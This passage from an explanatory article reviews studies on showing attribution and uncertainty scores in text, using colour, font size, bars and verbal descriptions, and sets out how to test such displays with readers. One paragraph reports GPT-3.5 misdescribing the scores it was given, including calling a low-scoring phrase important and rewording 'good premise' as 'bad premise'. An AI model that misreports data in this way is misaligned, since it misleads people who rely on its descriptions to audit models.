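The evidence therefore favours font size for finding the word with the highest score, as long as that word scores clearly above the rest. The text experiment used only one larger size, and the tag cloud tasks had no correct answer. The experiments of Alexander and colleagues are a better guide when several scores are close. In those experiments, people often missed a short word when its font was only slightly larger than that of longer words.

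Bars have the best support for comparing two scores or estimating their ratio. Felix and colleagues found smaller errors with bars than with font size or colour, and Schuff and colleagues found that bars avoid the bias from word length. Because one study measured accuracy and the other measured bias, their agreement is stronger evidence than two similar experiments would be. None of these experiments asked people to rank a whole set of words, so the evidence for using bars this way is indirect.

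No display has a proven advantage for judging a phrase or a whole text. The two topic tasks come closest to testing this, but people only had to understand the words, not combine their values. Someone could see that a review was about waiting times without knowing whether "so funny" outweighed "unfriendly".

In the tag clouds, the number of letters had a weaker effect than font size. Word length clearly biased the ratings in the heat maps, but in the English heat-map study the score itself had by far the largest effect. A long word with a low score will rarely look like the most important word in a sentence, but it can look more important than a short word with the same score.

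Sources also differ on colour intensity. Felix and colleagues cite the tag-cloud study by Bateman and colleagues as showing that it is one of the best ways to show importance, along with font size, weight and hue. Bateman and colleagues themselves report that size and weight had stronger effects. Colour was also among the less accurate encodings in the ratio task. The case for using colour in running text therefore rests on its practical advantages rather than its accuracy.

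### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured how accurately people read token scores from colour, font size and bars in the same running text. The table shows what each of the closest experiments lacks.

| Study | Material | Displays | Values for single words | Answers with a correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues | Sentences | Colour, bars | Yes | No |
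| Felix and colleagues, ratio task | Sets of keywords | Letter colour, font size, bars, circles | Yes | Yes |
| Strobelt and colleagues | Text of 673 words | Nine marks, including colour and larger type | No, only marked or unmarked | Yes |
| Huth and colleagues | Short texts | Highlights, icons, small charts | No | Yes, but about facts in the text |

In the study by Carvallo and colleagues, medical experts judged how helpful coloured backgrounds and bars were in running text. People may prefer a display that they read less accurately, so these opinions can't be used to compare how accurately people read the two.

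A designer who combines the existing results has to assume that they carry over to sentences. But the advantage of bars in the ratio task may shrink when the bars are only 20 pixels tall and stand on different lines, and font size may stand out less when every word has a different size. That assumption is plausible enough to guide a first design, but the design would still need testing.

Most designers seem to choose colour because it is practical and familiar. Handler and colleagues chose it after preliminary experiments and considered text of varying size often difficult to read. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), the researchers needed to show how uncertain a language model was about each word of its answer, and they used red backgrounds because this was common practice. They calculated the uncertainty from the probabilities that the model gave to the word's tokens:

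uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability)

If a word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its uncertainty is 0.4. Readers can point at a word to see the exact number and set a threshold so that only the more uncertain words stand out. With these additions, they avoid two weaknesses of colour: having to estimate a value from a shade and having to look at a text full of pale backgrounds. The study compared levels of detail, such as uncertainty for single words, but not encodings, so it can't show whether readers would have done better with bars.

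## Testing a display on readers

A tool builder can run the missing experiment on a small scale by comparing colour, font size and bars on the texts and screens the tool's users will have.

### Known scores and questions with right answers

The first round should use random scores. A real sentiment model would usually give "funny" a high score and "was" a low one, so people could answer correctly without looking at the display. The questions should be about the scores, not about how important a word seems. Each word should occur only once in its sentence, as in the study by Schuff and colleagues, so that a question can refer to only one place in the text.

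Purely random scores produce too many easy questions. It is better to first choose the difference between the two words' scores, such as 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, and then pick at random which word gets the higher score.

Suppose the restaurant sentence gets these scores: "The" (0.15), "waiter" (0.60), "was" (0.90), "unfriendly" (0.30), "but" (0.75), "so" (0.45), "funny" (0.20) and the full stop (0.05). The table shows a question for each reading task.

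| Reading task | Question | Right answer | Direction of error to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest | Which word has the highest score? | "was" | Whether people pick a longer word |
| Compare two | Which scores higher, "so" or "unfriendly"? | "so" | Whether errors favour the longer word |
| Rank | Put "waiter", "but" and "so" in order, highest first. | "but", "waiter", "so" | Which words people swap |
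| Estimate a ratio | What percentage of the score of "waiter" does "unfriendly" have? | 50% | The answer minus 50 |
| Judge a phrase as a whole | Which has the higher total, "so funny" or "unfriendly"? | "so funny" (0.65 against 0.30) | Whether errors favour the side with more letters |

For ratios, the builder needs both the average error, which shows bias, and the average size of the errors, which also reflects imprecision. Cleveland and McGill's logarithmic measure ignores the direction of an error, so it can't show bias.

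The builder should also record how long each answer takes and compare the median times, so that one long pause doesn't distort the result. Accuracy can be compared between displays only when readers do the same task on each, because guessing is right half the time when comparing two words but only one time in eight when looking for the largest of eight scores.

### Varying what should not matter

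Word length, neighbouring words and line breaks should not affect the answers, so the test should vary them on purpose. For comparisons of two words, there are eight combinations:

- The higher score belongs to the longer word or the shorter one.
- The neighbouring words have high scores or low ones.
- The two words stand on the same line or on different lines.

With three questions for each combination, a person answers 24 questions per display. In half of these questions, the longer word has the higher score. If people get 95% of that half right but only 75% of the other half, the display has a word-length bias that the 85% average would not show. The text column needs a fixed width so that lines break in the same places on every screen.

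Each sentence should appear in every display, with different people seeing each version, so that no display has easier sentences than the others. The order of the displays matters too. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of presenting AI answers, here called A to D, in four orders: ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each display comes first once and directly follows every other display once. However, everyone saw the four sets of texts in the same order, so a difficult last set would look like fatigue. With three displays, a builder can use all six possible orders and vary the order of the texts separately.

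The second round repeats the questions with real scores, after the tool has merged and scaled them. Real scores are often less even than random ones, with a few large values and many close to zero. In the study by Jacovi and colleagues, the effect of neighbouring words also changed between random and SHAP scores, so good results in the first round may not carry over. Readers can again use the meaning of the words as a clue, so another group should answer the same questions from plain text, and only accuracy above that group's level is due to the display.

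### How many people to test

To compare two displays, a builder can estimate the number of judgements needed for each with this formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct answers that the builder wants to tell apart. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 90% and 80%, the result is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 judgements per display. For 85% and 80%, it is about 902.

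The formula assumes independent judgements, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, because some people are more careful or have better eyesight. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for identical answers. If each person gives *m* answers, the builder has to multiply the number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* assumed an ICC of 0.20 when planning its study. The table uses the same value for a test that has to tell 90% from 80%, with different people for each display.

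| Answers per person | Multiply by | Judgements per display | People per display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 470 | 59 |
| 24 | 5.6 | 1,098 | 46 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 2,117 | 43 |

Longer sessions soon stop helping. Even with an unlimited number of answers from each person, the test would need about 40 people per display.

If everyone uses every display, differences between people mostly cancel out. With 24 answers per display, seven people would in theory be enough if the better display helped everyone equally, but that is unlikely when some people see colours less well than others. Testing 24 or 30 people would be safer, and both numbers divide evenly among the six display orders.

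Some participants' data will be unusable. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* recruited 275 people online and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks.

### Faults and how to spot them

| Fault | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Answers get faster or more accurate during the session | Begin with practice questions and vary the order of the displays |
| Guessing | Very fast answers, with accuracy near chance even for large differences | Include a few obvious questions and exclude people who fail them |
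| Opinions about the text | Errors favour emotional or meaningful words in every display | Ask about scores instead of importance |
| Unequal drop-out | More people quit with one display than with another | Report how many people started and finished with each |
| Questions that are too easy | Nearly everyone is right with every display | Use smaller differences between scores |
| A misunderstood ratio question | Many answers of 200% where the right answer is 50% | Show a worked example first |
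| Poor colour vision or a poor screen | One person does badly with colour but well with bars | Ask about colour vision and show sample colours |

The builder should set the rules for excluding people before looking at the results. Schuff and colleagues hid three trap sentences in the last two thirds of the session, when attention is most likely to fade. They replaced one of their 50 participants, who had failed all three, and discarded 50 ratings that had taken a minute or more.

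Drop-out is easy to overlook. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to sort research abstracts by topic. When each page contained six long abstracts, 41% of the workers offered highlighted text took the job, but only 23% of those offered plain text did. The workers who accepted plain text may have been more committed, which would make plain text look better than it is.

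Their results also show why a very short test can mislead. Only the workers with highlights made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, so a test that ended after the first page would have missed this advantage.

### From reading scores to judging a model

Someone can read every score correctly and still misjudge the model, so whether highlighted words help people make better decisions has to be tested separately. Early evidence on this was discouraging.

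In their main experiment, Ramírez and colleagues collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 workers, who classified abstracts and product reviews. Other people had marked the evidence for each answer, and the researchers sorted these marks by quality. Depending on the group, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the documents had useful highlights.

When all the highlights were useful, the median time to decide whether a product review was about a book fell from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds, while median accuracy stayed at 94%. Highlights did not reliably improve accuracy for any kind of document. With product reviews, workers did worst when a third of the highlights were useful, and better when none were. The researchers think that workers who saw only useless highlights learned to ignore them, and that this also explains why this group was surprisingly fast.

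These highlights marked evidence for the right answer, which attribution scores don't always do. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested attribution scores themselves. They told 136 people that an AI had answered questions about short texts, and asked each person to judge eight of the answers as correct or incorrect. Half of the answers were wrong. The heat maps coloured only the 15 highest-scoring words. The table shows the groups that judged the same set of questions.

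| Highlights in the text | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| None | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method | 87 of 120 (73%) |
| Words marked by people | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| Only the answer | 86 of 120 (72%) |

The differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.28), but the study was also too small to rule out a useful effect, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. With eight answers per person and an ICC of 0.20, 120 judgements carry about as much information as 50 independent ones, which is a quarter of the number needed to distinguish 90% from 80%.

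Whether people accepted the AI's answer depended far more on whether it was correct than on the display. Across all groups, including some with written explanations, people accepted 95% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones. An attribution map shows which words led to an answer, even when the answer is wrong. If those words look relevant, the map may make a wrong answer more convincing.

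People who trusted the AI more judged its answers less accurately, with a correlation of −0.38. This is partly due to the study's design, because distrust helps when half the answers are wrong. With a model that is nearly always right, the same distrust would lead people to reject good answers. Pafla and colleagues advise designers to offer such maps as a way to explore a text and not to call them explanations.

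Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) found the same danger with highlights that link an answer to the question. In *HoT*, they had language models tag the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. Colouring these passages cut the average time for checking an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped people recognise correct answers. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to persuade people that it was right.

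### Highlighting the words that may be wrong

A reader checking an answer mainly needs to know where it might be wrong. Some tools therefore highlight the words or sentences in the model's output that are most likely to contain errors, instead of highlighting parts of the input.

Whether highlighting helps readers can depend on the score used to choose what to highlight. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, asked 30 programmers to correct code written by an AI. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability was no better than no highlighting. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

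In one example, the low-probability highlight fell on the name of a function, where many names would do. The highlight for predicted edits fell on a 1 that should have been −1. These predictions were close to a best case, because the researchers got them by having nine other programmers correct the same code. A real tool would have to predict changes to code that no one has corrected yet.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong half the time. Red backgrounds on low-probability words were meant as a warning, but they raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Accuracy was 65% with the backgrounds and 66% without. Perhaps people agreed more because they took the many pale words as a sign that the answer was reliable, but the study did not test this. In an earlier experiment, summarised in *When Should I Trust This?*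 (2026), highlighting uncertain passages had almost the opposite effect. People relied less on wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones.

The best recent result comes from Kamei and colleagues (November 2026). Twelve people answered questions about fictional company documents. They had help from AI answers, some with planted errors, and could open the documents to check. The table shows how often they chose the right answer.

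| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| One colour for contradictions, another for unsupported statements | 87.5% |
| Two colours with written reasons | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting clearly beat plain text, but the differences between them could be due to chance. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the program that chose the highlights flagged all 104 faulty sentences and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. In a smaller follow-up where the researchers deliberately mislabelled some sentences, readers were less accurate.

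Professional translators benefited less. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct machine translations into Italian or Dutch, with or without highlights on possible errors. The highlights did not make the translators consistently faster, even when they marked passages that other professionals had agreed to change. But translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted.

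Highlights can also lead people to make changes they would not otherwise make. The Italian translators changed 12–16% of the text with highlights and 5% without, while the Dutch translators changed 9–11% with highlights and 14% without. To check whether the highlights marked real problems, Sarti and colleagues compared them with the changes made by translators who had worked without highlights. Those changes overlapped more with the real highlights than with random ones, so the highlights did carry useful information. Only three translators worked with each display in each language, so the difference between Italian and Dutch may partly reflect individual habits.

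Asking people what they like cannot replace such tests. Most of the translators thought the highlights had not helped them find errors. Kamei and colleagues found the reverse when people ranked the version with written reasons as the most useful, although it brought no measurable gain over two colours. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people preferred a display that coloured every phrase by how factual it was, but the researchers had written the scores by hand, so this preference doesn't show how well the display would work with a program that makes mistakes.

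### Putting scores into sentences

A tool can also describe the scores in words. For the restaurant sentence, it might print, "'Unfriendly' counted most against 'positive', and 'funny' counted most for it." This description doesn't depend on colour vision or word length, but it has to leave out most of the scores.

In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) measure a description's coverage by adding up the absolute scores of the words it mentions and dividing by the total for all the words in the text. With the original scores, a description that mentions "unfriendly" and "funny" covers 1.05 of 1.55, or 68%. Adding "so" would raise the coverage to 84%.

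The researchers compared heat maps with two kinds of description. In one, a program found high-scoring words and short passages and inserted them into fixed sentences. In the other, GPT-3.5 received the text with a score after each word and wrote the description. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read film reviews and news articles with these explanations and predicted which label a model had chosen. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how easy each explanation was to understand.

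| Explanation | Film reviews: correct predictions | When the model was wrong | News: correct predictions | Ease, films / news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 91% | 74% | 80% | 4.4 / 5.0 |
| Fixed sentences | 88% | 64% | 80% | 4.7 / 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 85% | 78% | 5.9 / 5.8 |

People found the GPT-3.5 descriptions easiest to understand, but predicted the model's label better with them only when the texts were film reviews. Fixed sentences had no clear advantage over heat maps. Most people can guess the label of a film review by reading it, and the study had no group that saw the text alone, so it can't show how much any of the explanations helped.

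GPT-3.5 also misreported some of the scores. It treated two of the lowest-scoring words in a news article as important, and in one description it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly in all the news articles but in only 72.5% of the film reviews, where it often confused them with negative sentiment. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date, but readers can still miss a wrong number in a fluent description. A program can check that every quoted word occurs in the text and has one of the highest scores. Fixed sentence templates avoid these errors, though Feldhus and colleagues admit that they are repetitive.

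A description works best next to a display that shows all the scores. Readers can learn directly from the description which word mattered most, for example, and use the display to check what the description left out.

### Testing judgement as well as reading

These studies measured people's decisions, so when highlights didn't help, people may have misread the scores, or the scores may have been no use for the task. A builder can distinguish these causes by asking the same people to judge the model and then to answer a question about the scores. The judgement should come first, because a question about a particular score would draw attention to the word it belongs to.

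The judgement readers make also needs a right answer. A good question for an auditor is whether the model would give the same legal advice if the request contained a different name, because the builder can check the answer by changing the name and running the model again. One group should answer from only the text and the model's output, to show how much people can work out without the scores.

If people who read the scores correctly judge the model no better than people who misread them, a clearer display is unlikely to help. If they judge it better, that may be because they are more careful people. Assigning displays to readers at random avoids this problem. If bars then lead to more accurate readings than colour but not to better judgements, the builder has good reason to work on the scores instead of the display.

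A test needs separate results for correct and wrong outputs, because a display that makes people more trusting will improve their judgements of correct outputs and worsen their judgements of wrong ones. Separate results require more judgements. People in the study by Pafla and colleagues rejected 52% of the wrong answers. To detect an improvement to 62%, a builder would need about 380 independent judgements of wrong answers for each display.
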